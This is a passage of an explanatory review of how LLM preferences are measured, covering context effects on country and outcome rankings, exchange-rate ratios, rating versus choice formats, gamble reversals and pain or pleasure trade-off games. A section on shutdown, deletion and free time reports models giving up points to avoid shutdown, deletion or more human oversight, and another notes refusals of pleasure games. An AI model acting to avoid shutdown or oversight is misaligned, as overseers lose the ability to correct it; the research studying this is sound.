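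In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, and a "neutral" prompt that named no such task. In the Reddit version, they opened the prompt with "You are writing a reddit post", listed the two options, and then told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The model could write up to 768 tokens, or word fragments, and had to end with one of the two options. They never told the model to act as a different person.

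The researchers tested five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made 126,000 choices between countries and 122,500 between outcomes such as saved lives and sums of money, for a total of more than 1.2 million choices across the five models.

### Country rankings

The country experiment followed up a study by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who had found that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries. Trhlik and colleagues compared seven countries from the Global North and eight from the Global South on six traits. Four were subjective, such as having "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures.

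For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether choices differed between each pair of contexts. Of the 300 tests, 111 (37%) found a significant difference, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a significant difference in 33 of its 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B in only 15. Differences were significant in 40% of tests for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones, so the context sometimes changed answers to factual questions as well. The tests don't measure how large the differences were.

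One measure of a model's regional lean is the average rank of the Southern countries minus that of the Northern ones. If every Northern country ranked above every Southern one, this gap would be 7.5 places. Averaged across the models, the gap varied between contexts by 1.9 places on subjective traits and by 0.4 on objective traits. Compared with their own averages, all five models shifted towards the South in the vlog context and towards the North in the neutral one. On subjective traits, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the South overall, so the finding for GPT-4o-mini does not apply to every model.

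To see whether ordinary changes to a prompt would do the same, the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with slightly different wording. For example, "You are writing a reddit post" became "You are composing a reddit post". The gaps on subjective traits were as follows, with positive numbers favouring the North:

| Context | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
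| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Paraphrasing changed the gap by at most a third of a place, while changing the context shifted it by two places. Most of that two-place range comes from the vlog, and the other four contexts differ by less than half a place in the original wording.

Significance tests on the choices show the same pattern. The paraphrase produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changes to the sampling temperature produced one in 8 of 150 (5%), about the rate expected by chance. For the same model, the context produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Its effect was similar under the paraphrased wording, where 31 of 60 tests (52%) were significant.

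These baselines support the claim that context matters more than incidental wording, but they cover only one model, one task and one very light paraphrase. They don't show that context matters more than a rewording that changes the question, such as stating who dies.

### Stable order and shifting ranks

For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues chose 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*, including one death averted in each of seven world regions, sums of money won or owed, 100 elephants saved, an AI system gaining computing power, and nuclear war. In each context, the models compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order. The researchers then fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each context.

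The broad order of the outcomes barely depended on the context. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, which corresponds to a typical shift of about four places among 50 outcomes, by the formula in the previous section. The simple average shift was lower, at 2.5 places, because a few outcomes moved much further than the rest.

Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The two figures are compatible because an outcome can move a few places without changing the overall order much. Each outcome also had ten chances to be counted in the 60.8%, one for each pair of contexts. When each pair is counted separately, only 21.9% of the comparisons showed a significant change. The researchers based these tests on repeated resampling of the votes and corrected for the number of tests, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the changes.

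Nuclear war stayed near the bottom in every context, but the ranking of lives in different regions was less stable. For the 14 outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts was only 0.42 in Qwen3 30B and 0.59 in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.96 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall correlation can therefore be 0.96 even when the outcomes most relevant to a bias audit are substantially reordered.

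Some of the low correlations come from very small groups of outcomes. Claude's lowest correlation for self-preservation was 0.80, but that group had only four outcomes, so swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking is enough to produce it. Claude's ranking of preventing an AI from modifying itself shows the effect of context more concretely. In the school essay, Claude ranked this above averting one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other contexts.

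Ranks can also make trivial differences look large. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 22,500 texts and used classifiers to score them for emotion and personality. The ranking of the models changed between contexts, but the scores typically differed from those of a reference text by only about 0.3 percentage points. The researchers warn against reading the changes in rank as large differences in behaviour.

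### The 2.47-fold shift in exchange rates

The most striking figure in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* is that exchange rates between outcomes shift by a factor of 2.47 at the median. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each context, ignoring the sign. They then divided the largest of the five results by the smallest. They also calculated the average factor separating two contexts, which is smaller:

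| Model | Largest ÷ smallest, median pair of outcomes | Average factor between two contexts, median pair | Largest ÷ smallest, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 1.30 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 1.45 | 10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 | 1.52 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 1.54 | 156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 1.85 | 76 |

The five medians in the first column average 2.47, and those in the second average about 1.55. The second figure is the better guide to how much a result would change in one other context. The first depends on the number of contexts, because adding more can only widen the range. If the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed across contexts, an average factor of 1.55 between two contexts implies a largest-to-smallest ratio of about 2.5 across five contexts and 3.3 across ten.

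The ratios also depend on the scale's zero point, which the researchers set at "no change from the current state" in every context. This makes ratios unstable for outcomes that are barely better or worse than no change. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2, and outcome B moves from 0.1 in one context to 0.3 in another. The ratio of A to B falls from 20 to 6.7, a threefold shift. If B had instead moved from 2.0 to 2.2, the ratio would have fallen by only about 9%. Near-zero utilities are a likely reason for the very large shifts in the last column.

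A change in how much the model likes "no change" also alters every ratio in that context. Suppose A and B have utilities of 2 and 1, a ratio of 2. If "no change" drops by 1 relative to everything else, A and B become 3 and 2 and the ratio falls to 1.5, but the model would still choose between A and B exactly as before. This may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which the researchers found strongly disliked the status quo in the Reddit context.

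Trhlik and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by comparing every outcome with receiving $1 million or $100 million, which the model probably values well above zero. The median shift is 1.92 or 2.09 across all types of outcome, and about 1.9 for human lives. Near-zero denominators therefore don't fully explain the median shift, although a change in how much the model favors the status quo would still affect these figures.

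None of these ratios gives the number of lives in one region that equals one life in another, although the paper's abstract suggests they do. Suppose one life in region A has a utility of 1 and one life in region B has a utility of 0.5, so the ratio is 2. If utility follows the logarithmic curves in *Utility Engineering*, the number of lives in B that equals one life in A is exp(0.5/a), where a is the slope. That is 1.6 lives if the slope is 1 and 148 if it is 0.1. Trhlik and colleagues offered only one death or one year of life in each region, so their data can't determine the slope.

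The figure also lacks a noise baseline. Even if context had no effect, the five fitted scales would differ because the models' answers vary between draws. If each ratio had a random error of about 20%, five runs of the same prompt would typically give a largest-to-smallest ratio of 1.5. The paraphrase and temperature checks cover only the country task. Running the neutral prompt five times and calculating the same statistic would provide a baseline.

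The rank tests show that context changes some utilities by more than chance would, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole shift. But the 2.47 figure depends on the rest of the protocol as well as context. For example, Qwen3 30B's figure fell from 2.33 to 1.36 when it had to answer without reasoning first.

### A bare prompt is also a context

Trhlik and colleagues argue that asking a question without a surrounding task is itself a context, though researchers often treat it as the neutral way to find out what a model prefers. A model has to infer from the prompt what sort of reply is expected, and a bare choice between A and B looks like a quiz or a psychological questionnaire. If that setting affects the answers, there is no special reason to treat them as the model's underlying preferences.

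The neutral prompt produced its own pattern of answers. All five models leaned further towards the Global North under it than they did on average. Their written reasoning was formal, like a school essay, and used more hedging words such as "perhaps" than in any other context. In the utility experiment, outcomes moved an average of 2.7 places between the neutral prompt and the other contexts, compared with 3.0 for Reddit and 2.3 for each of the remaining three contexts.

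These differences show that the neutral prompt is not an average of the others, but Trhlik and colleagues overstate the results when they call it "often an outlier". Its vocabulary was close to that of the news article, and Llama 3.3 70B's preference for the Global North was similar under both. A bare prompt can still be a useful reference point because other researchers can easily reproduce it, but it can't substitute for testing other contexts.

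Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not separate the effect of context on a model's preferences from its effect on what the model infers the user expects. A model writing a vlog may pick the country that would suit the video, just as a speechwriter can argue for a policy without supporting it. The prompts asked which option the model preferred, but they also told it to reason as part of the writing task.

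The distinction matters a great deal for the claim that a model has no stable preferences, but hardly at all for predicting what a model will put in a news article, for which a test in that context is the most relevant one. To investigate, researchers could let the model finish the article and then ask, in the same conversation, which option it would choose outside the task. If its answers matched those from the neutral prompt, the context probably changed only what the model wrote for the article. If they stayed different, the effect would extend beyond the writing task.

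## Ratings, choices, prices and thresholds

Most of the experiments so far made models choose between two options. Researchers can also ask for a rating or a price, or repeat a choice while raising the cost of one option. These *response modes* produce different kinds of number, even for the same outcomes:

| Response mode | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated rating | How good is this outcome, from 1 to 5? | A position on a fixed scale |
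| Comparison | Which of these two outcomes is better? | The share of answers each one wins |
| Price | What is the lowest price at which you would sell this bet? | An amount of money |
| Threshold | Points or no pain, asked again as the pain gets worse | The pain level at which most answers switch |

A rating can show that a model considers two options equally bad, while a comparison shows only which one it prefers.

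Researchers can also infer a price from choices. For choices between two flights, *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) fits the formula

score for flight A = α + β_price · (difference in price) + β_time · (difference in travel time).

The price of a saved hour is β_time/β_price. If β_time is −1 per hour and β_price is −0.02 per dollar, the implied price is $50 per hour. If β_price were −0.01, it would be $100. A weak reaction to price therefore inflates the figure, just as a low slope inflates an exchange rate. The study reports a price only when β_price is negative and at least twice its standard error. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that even well-estimated prices could shift with the option order, wording, currency and temperature, and that some models were more robust than others.

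### Ceilings and ties

Suppose a model values three outcomes at 4.7, 5.2 and 5.9 on a scale with no upper limit. If it must rate them in whole numbers from 1 to 5, all three get a 5 and appear tied. Pairwise comparisons still show a clear order. If the three values are Bradley–Terry scores, the second outcome beats the first in 62% of comparisons, and the third beats the second in 67% and the first in 77%.

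Separate ratings often tie when models judge other models' work. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparisons of the same pairs tied on only 3.9%. Direct comparison raised the judge's effective accuracy at finding the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%, so it broke many of the ties correctly. Questions about values rarely have a correct answer, which makes it harder to tell whether a broken tie reflects a preference or a position bias.

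Scores that cluster near the top of the scale can also affect rankings. In *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models generate hypotheses, judges gave at least 4 out of 5 in 95% to 98% of assessments in scientific fields. The rankings from scores and from comparisons put about 76% to 91% of pairs in the same order, depending on the field.

A ceiling on ratings can hide a difference between two answers but can't reverse it, because rounding never puts a lower number above a higher one. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that answers with lower scores sometimes win direct comparisons, and attributes this mainly to the coarse five-point scale. The scale can't fully explain these reversals, so the judge's opinion must also vary between questions or rest on different considerations when it sees both answers. In *STONIC* (2026), the language model GLM-4.7 rated one response highest when it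 scored each separately, but a different response won all eight comparisons.

Some findings hold when the format changes. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose among three strategies for handling emotions. The more conscientious characters expressed genuine emotion less often. The same pattern appeared when the model instead rated each strategy from 1 to 5, with a correlation of −0.516.

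### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often chose the safer P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, which offered a bigger prize but a lower chance of winning. A preregistered experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for the same reversal, using 28 pairs of bets. Each model chose between the two bets in a pair and named a selling price for each, with every question asked in a separate conversation. The experimenter asked each question ten times at the model's lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest, in three versions of the prompt.

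Let c be the share of choices that favour the P bet, and v the probability that a randomly drawn price for the P bet exceeds one for the $ bet, with ties counted as half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model chooses the P bet 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time, the reversal rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. The first term covers choosing the P bet while pricing the $ bet higher, and the second covers the opposite.

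In the main version of the prompt, the averages across the four models were as follows:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the totals alone are not very informative. The imbalance between the two directions is more useful, because random answers would split evenly between them. Choices favoured the P bet by 29 percentage points more than prices did at the lowest settings, and by 20 points at the highest.

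Inconsistency fell in all four models at the highest setting, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. Visible replies grew from 47 to 452 tokens on average, but longer replies don't fully explain the drop, because Gemini's became slightly shorter and its inconsistency still fell. The experimenter also included eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better. Inconsistency was low on these, so the models could compare gambles when they did not have to trade better odds against a larger prize.

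### Scale compatibility

One explanation of such reversals is *scale compatibility*, the idea that people give more weight to an attribute when their answer is in the same units. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the prize should count for more when someone names a price. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) cites research from 1990 that found this difference in weights. The effect also appears outside gambling. In a study of plans to clean up a polluted beach, described in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), 48% of people chose one plan directly, but only 12% favoured it when they had to fill in a missing figure that would make the two plans equal.

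A small formula shows how a change of weight can reverse a preference. Suppose the value of a bet with probability p of winning x dollars is

ln p + w · ln x,

where w is the weight on the prize. Compare an 80% chance of $5 with a 20% chance of $20, both worth $4 on average. The safer bet's advantage is (1 − w) · ln 4. If w is 0.8 when choosing, the safer bet is ahead by 0.28. If w is 1.2 when pricing, it is behind by the same amount.

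Researchers could test this on language models by asking for an answer in another unit, such as the chance of winning $10 that would be as good as the bet. The odds should then get more weight, and the safer bet should come out ahead more often. Without such a test, it is harder to rule out other causes, such as the models having learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversals. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) instead links reversals to how hard the options are to compare, and finds the same pattern when people choose between delayed payments and then value them.

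### Can noise explain the reversals?

As O'Donoghue and colleagues point out, choices and prices can also disagree because one is noisier than the other. Suppose a model truly prefers the $ bet by an amount m, and that normally distributed noise has standard deviation σc in choices and σv in prices. Then

P(choose P bet) = Φ(−m/σc)

P(price P bet higher) = Φ(−m/σv).

More noise moves a share closer to 50% but never past it. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if the noise is symmetric, one chooser's two shares must fall on the same side of 50%. Researchers can rarely check this in people because they seldom ask one person the same question many times, but they can easily do so with a language model.

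The averages from the gambling experiment pass this test. At the lowest reasoning settings, a model that chose the P bet 47.5% of the time and priced it higher 18% of the time would match both rows of the table. Both shares are below 50%, so a stable preference for the $ bet could produce them, though the model's choices would have to be about 15 times as noisy as its prices. At the highest settings, the matching shares are 27% and 7%, and the model's choices would have to be only about 2.4 times as noisy as its prices.

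The experimenter argued that the reversals were not just noise, because the two shares differed by an average of 34.2 percentage points at the lowest settings and 27.1 at the highest. With ten answers per question, random answering would produce a gap of roughly 16 points. The larger gaps are good evidence against equal noise, but they don't rule out unequal noise. A better test would count the pairs for which a model's shares fall clearly on opposite sides of 50%, as in the example of 80% and 35%, because averages over 28 pairs and four models can obscure many such cases.

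### Rating cover letters

Khan and colleagues tested several changes of response format on a more practical task. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions, including *power distance*, which is how far a culture accepts unequal power, and *uncertainty avoidance*, which is discomfort with ambiguity. The five models from their survey experiment then evaluated the letters, and the researchers varied four parts of the protocol:

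- **Comparison or isolated rating:** models either rated their preference between two letters or rated each letter alone, both on five-point scales.
- **Number of points:** the scale had four, five or six points.
- **Role:** the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.
- **Rationale:** models either gave only a rating or added two or three sentences of explanation.

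The table gives the effect sizes, with asterisks marking those significant at the 5% level:

| Dimension | Comparison or isolated rating | Number of points | Role | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
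| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Fourteen of the 24 effects are significant. Only changing the number of points significantly affected power distance, and no dimension was significantly affected by all four changes. The comparison and rationale columns show the difference between two mean ratings, while the other two show the standard deviation of three means, so effect sizes are not directly comparable between the two pairs of columns.

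Comparisons produced more varied and more extreme preferences than the isolated ratings implied. Ties could explain this, because when two good letters both score 4, their ratings imply no preference between them.

The number of points on a scale could change the measured preference even if a model's verbal answers stayed the same, because the researchers converted every scale to run from 0 to 1. "Very likely" becomes 1 on the four-point scale but 0.8 on the six-point scale, which adds "Extremely likely" above it. "Likely" becomes 0.67 on the four-point scale and 0.6 on the six-point scale. A model that called one letter "very likely" to succeed and the other "likely" would show a preference of 0.33 on the four-point scale and 0.2 on the six-point scale.

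The prompts differ in more than the job title, though Khan and colleagues call the changes of role trivial. The hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could reasonably favour a letter with a long-term outlook. Long-term orientation was also the dimension that changed most between roles.

Requesting a rationale had the largest single effect, 0.770, but the prompt was ambiguous about when the model should give it. The instructions were to explain the reasoning before rating, but the template put the rating on the first line and the reasoning on the second. A model that followed the template would have settled on its rating before writing any explanation.

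### Giving up points to avoid pain

Threshold tests measure how averse a model is to something by checking what it will give up to avoid it. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted a method from animal research. They told nine models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In one version, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". In another, choosing 2 brought pleasure. They described the intensity either with numbers from 1 to 10 or with eight phrases, which ran from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times.

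They estimated the probability of choosing 3 with the formula

P(choose 3) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β0 + β1 · intensity))).

The *switch point* is the intensity at which the probability is 50%, and it equals −β0/β1. With β0 = 8 and β1 = −1.6, the switch point is 5. The model would choose 3 about 83% of the time at a pain level of 4 and 17% of the time at 6. Each extra point of pain multiplies the odds of choosing 3 by 0.2, the same as the estimate for GPT-4o.

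Keeling and colleagues say that a model makes a trade-off when the majority of its answers switch from maximising points to avoiding pain or seeking pleasure beyond some threshold. All nine models always chose 3 when there was no pain or pleasure, but only four made a trade-off in any condition:

| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words | Pleasure in numbers | Pleasure in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
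| Command R+ | Yes | Yes, except at "excruciating" | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o mini | No | No | No | Yes |

Results for GPT-4o on pain and GPT-4o mini on pleasure differed depending on whether intensity was given in numbers or words. Some models may have misread the words. Cohere's Command R+ went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating". It also chose "extremely mild" pleasure more often than "mild" pleasure, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

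Refusals also complicate the results. Claude 3 Opus refused all 50 games that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, in some cases saying that it resembled addiction. The regression groups refusals with all other answers that give up points, so it counts turning down the pleasure the same as seeking it.

A model can have a preference without showing a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 consistently avoided pain, at every level and in both formats. Their switch point could lie below the lowest level tested, or they might avoid any amount of pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training could cause this avoidance, and they expect switch points to move when the prompt changes. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) found the same near-total avoidance in Google's Gemma 2 9B with both numbers and words, although the format affected how often it chose the pleasure.

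Using a switch point also assumes that a model that accepts an offer will accept a better one. This did not hold for most models in *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which measured how much money would compensate a user for inconveniences such as waiting. The models often rejected or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience, and the explanations from some models described the offer as suspicious.

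Whether a model's behaviour looks specific to pain can also depend on the alternative it is offered. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes experiments that add a signal associated with pain to a model's internal activity, then let the model press a button that ends the signal but has increasing drawbacks. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) re-examined related tests in which the button also did harm. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, a model with 32 billion parameters made the harmful choice 56.2% of the time under the pain signal and 55.9% under a sadness signal. In other tests, the harmful button was no longer described as giving relief, and the alternative turned on a desk lamp. The pain signal then produced 13 to 76 percentage points more harmful choices than a random signal, and clearly more than the sadness signal did.

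### Shutdown, deletion and free time

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that could plausibly affect an AI system. Choosing 3 now led to less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, while choosing 2 brought free time. They tested eight models on each of the six outcomes, making 48 combinations, and collected 50 answers at each intensity level from 0 to 10. They included level 0, which meant no consequence, to check whether a model was reacting to the outcome or just to words such as "deletion".

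Mikaelson and colleagues set a stricter standard than Keeling and colleagues. To count as coherent, a preference had to meet three conditions:

- The intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choices.
- The gap between the low levels (0–5) and the high levels (6–10) was at least medium-sized, with a Cohen's d above 0.5. Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread around them.
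- The choices moved in one direction as the intensity rose, either gradually or in a sharp switch.

Intensity had a significant effect in 23 combinations, and 15 of those had a switch point within the tested range. Only five combinations met the full standard, while 17 counted as weak trade-offs and 26 showed no trade-off. Keeling and colleagues' definition would give a count closer to 15, so the choice of definition changes the number of apparent preferences by a factor of three.

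The requirement to move in one direction is especially strict, because a single reversal between neighbouring levels is enough to fail it. GPT-4o's willingness to accept restricted capabilities varied by 90 percentage points across the levels, with a Cohen's d of 3.43, yet it counted as weak because the change was "unstable". Even if GPT-4o's true probabilities followed its fitted curve exactly, chance alone would produce at least one reversal more than half the time with only 50 answers per level.

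Cohen's d also depends on where a switch occurs. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped choosing 3 as soon as there was any risk of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped between levels 4 and 5. Both switched completely from one level to the next, but d was 0.58 for Opus 4.1 and 2.89 for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1's value is lower only because nearly all of the low levels lie beyond its switch point.

Even a clear threshold may not show that a model cares about being shut down. It might avoid shutdown only because a model that is shut down can't earn more points. When the researchers told models that this was the final round, the changes in the models' choices did not consistently fit that explanation, although this test used only ten answers per level.

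Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preferences, but their "no trade-off" group includes very different behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices varied irregularly, by up to 34 percentage points, as the amount of free time offered changed. Claude Opus 4.1's choices did not change as the restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. It may have prioritised the points at every level, which would be a consistent preference.

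## Reasoning, free text and actions

Most of the models discussed so far answered with a single letter or number. In ordinary use, models also reason about problems, write text and perform tasks, and values measured from such short answers may not carry over to these uses.

### Reasoning before the answer

*Utility Engineering* derives its exchange rates from one-letter answers. In the online discussion of the paper, Mantas Mazeika wrote that adding reasoning "brings the exchange rates much closer to 1". He suggested thinking of the results without and with reasoning as "system 1 vs system 2 values", after psychologists' terms for fast intuition and slow deliberation. He said the paper would soon include the results with reasoning, but gave no figures. One reader took the comment to mean that the whole effect disappears, which is more than Mazeika claimed.

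It is also unclear whether reasoning reduced the bias or only made the model pay more attention to the number of lives. In the earlier worked example, a utility gap of 0.2 and a slope of 0.1 gave an exchange rate of 7.4. More attention to the number of lives could raise the slope to 1, while a weaker bias could shrink the gap to 0.02. Either change would lower the rate to 1.22. With equal numbers of lives, however, the model would still pick the favoured nationality 56% of the time after the first change, compared with 51% after the second, so these choice shares would show which change had occurred.

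Reasoning has no consistent effect on position bias in other studies. It reduced the bias in Won and colleagues' dilemmas but increased it in Buchanan and Foster's small models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models that reasoned before answering showed less position bias. When two questions were equally attractive, a reasoning model with average bias would pick the one in its favoured position 63% of the time, compared with 79% for a model that did not reason. For longer descriptions of work tasks, the figures were 64% and 92%. The two groups contain different models, and the reasoning models were generally more capable, so reasoning may not be the cause.

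Commenters on the exchange rates disagreed about whether answers given with or without reasoning matter more. One argued that any future AI deciding who lives or dies would almost certainly reason first. Another replied that decisions in war and medicine are urgent, which favours faster and cheaper models that answer without reasoning.

### One set of situations, three formats

*STONIC* compares formats most directly, by presenting models with the same 5,144 situations in three ways. The situations came from four existing sets: 3,000 dilemmas about AI, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. Each situation came with two written responses, or five in the smallest set.

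- **Rating:** the model saw one response at a time and said how similar it was to its own thoughts, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- **Choice:** the model saw two responses, in both orders, and picked the one closer to what it would do or endorse.
- **Free answer:** the model saw only the situation and wrote what should be done and why.

The researchers tested 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings. Twenty used models trained to follow instructions, and 15 used base models, which have only learned to continue text. Each configuration answered every prompt once, with random sampling switched off.

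A result counted as supported only if, in each of the four sets, at least 80% of the answers were valid and they covered at least 80 situations. The effect also had to remain significant after correction for the number of tests, point the same way in at least three sets, and keep its direction when any one set was left out. Each set had equal weight, so the 3,000 AI dilemmas could not outweigh the 104 social situations.

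Invalid answers were recorded as missing, not as neutral. Eighteen configurations, 14 of them base models, gave too few usable ratings or choices to compare the two. The instruction-trained version of Mistral Nemo gave valid choices almost every time but valid ratings less than 5% of the time. Counting its missing ratings as neutral would have made a failure to follow the format look like indifference.

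### From ratings to choices

To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers scored each pair 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings had tied. Choosing at random would average 0.5. All 17 configurations with enough data scored above that in every set of situations. Ten met all the rules in *STONIC*, and their averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, with a median of 0.73.

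Ties and contradictions both lower the score, but only contradictions suggest that a model's preferences are inconsistent. A model that tied on 40% of pairs and followed its ratings on all the others would score 0.8. A score of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that the models contradicted their ratings 27% of the time.

The order of the options affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second, and configurations chose the first option between 39% and 66% of the time. Because these biases run in opposite directions, their median is only about 2 percentage points, but their median size, ignoring direction, is about 7 points.

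The researchers also built a *value profile* for each format, meaning a model's scores on a fixed set of values. They used the ten broad values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include security, benevolence and power. Software estimated which values each response expressed. The rankings of the ten values then agreed to different degrees:

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation | Typical difference in a value's rank |
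|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 0.73 | 2.1 places |
| Choice and free answer | 0.50 | 2.9 places |
| Rating and free answer | 0.43 | 3.1 places |

Two unrelated rankings of ten values would typically differ by 4.1 places, so the free answers carry some of the same information. Models varied widely around the medians, with correlations for ratings and choices ranging from −0.38 to 0.95.

Some of the closer agreement between ratings and choices comes from the design. Both formats use the same written responses and the same software-generated scores for them, so a model that chooses what it rated highly will almost automatically produce two similar profiles. A free answer can raise considerations that none of the written responses mention. In a situation about divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but its own answer recommended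 a divorce lawyer and a plan.

The models also answered a standard 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The questionnaire's value rankings had a median correlation of 0.04 with those from free answers. On average, universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature, ranked second in the questionnaire and ninth in the free answers. Conformity ranked ninth in the questionnaire and first in the ratings. Power, however, came last in the questionnaire, the choices and the free answers. The questionnaire does not use the 5,144 situations, so the difference in content may matter as much as the format.

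In a stricter test, the researchers compared a model's free answer to a situation with its ratings in that situation and in others. The free answer was more similar to the ratings from the same situation, but the median gain in similarity was only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. No configuration met the coverage rules for this test, because the scoring software found no value in nearly half of the free answers. The researchers therefore treat the link between individual ratings and free answers as unmeasured rather than absent.

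### Preferring one's own answer

*STONIC* also tested whether each model preferred its own earlier free answer to the written responses. A comparison scored 1 if the model picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the written response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the rules preferred their own answers, with average scores from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79. The median configuration therefore picked its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons.

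This is the study's strongest link between free text and choices, but it may have little to do with values. The models' answers gave reasons, while most of the written responses only described an action. The researchers also didn't offer each model the answers of other models. The preference could therefore be for fuller explanations, or for text written by any language model.

### The scorer is part of the protocol

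Free-text answers need more interpretation than multiple-choice letters, because a person or program must decide which values the text expresses. *STONIC* scored the same free-text answers with five methods, two of which first extract short statements of what the text presents as important. The last column uses the sentence-by-sentence method as a reference, though it is not necessarily the most accurate.

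| Scoring method | Found any value | Found several values | Same leading value as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | 53% | 26% | 31% |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | 96% | 0.3% | 59% |
| DeBERTa, sentence by sentence | 97% | 1% | (reference) |
| DeBERTa, whole text | 97% | 13% | 82% |
| FULCRA | 97% | 96% | 32% |

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The DeBERTa classifiers detect whether a value is present, while ValueLlama and FULCRA also estimate whether the text supports or opposes it. An answer that attacks tradition would therefore score high on tradition with DeBERTa and low with the other two.

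The choice of method can reverse a conclusion about the models. ValueLlama ranked universalism ninth out of ten values in the free answers, while DeBERTa ranked it in the top three using the same extracted statements. Achievement fell from fourth with ValueLlama to the bottom two with DeBERTa.

The researchers then had people label 200 of the answers, with three labels for each. Agreement between the labels was moderate, at about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the majority saw a value in one answer but not in another, FULCRA gave the first answer the higher score 89% of the time. DeBERTa did so 78% of the time with extracted statements. FULCRA's figure covers only 91 of the answers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The main profiles, including the correlations of 0.43 and 0.50, use ValueLlama instead.

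All five methods of scoring the text ranked the models nearly the same for overall consistency, with correlations of at least 0.966 with the main ranking. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the consistency index also includes the match between ratings and choices, which is the same under every scoring method.

### Short answers and long arguments

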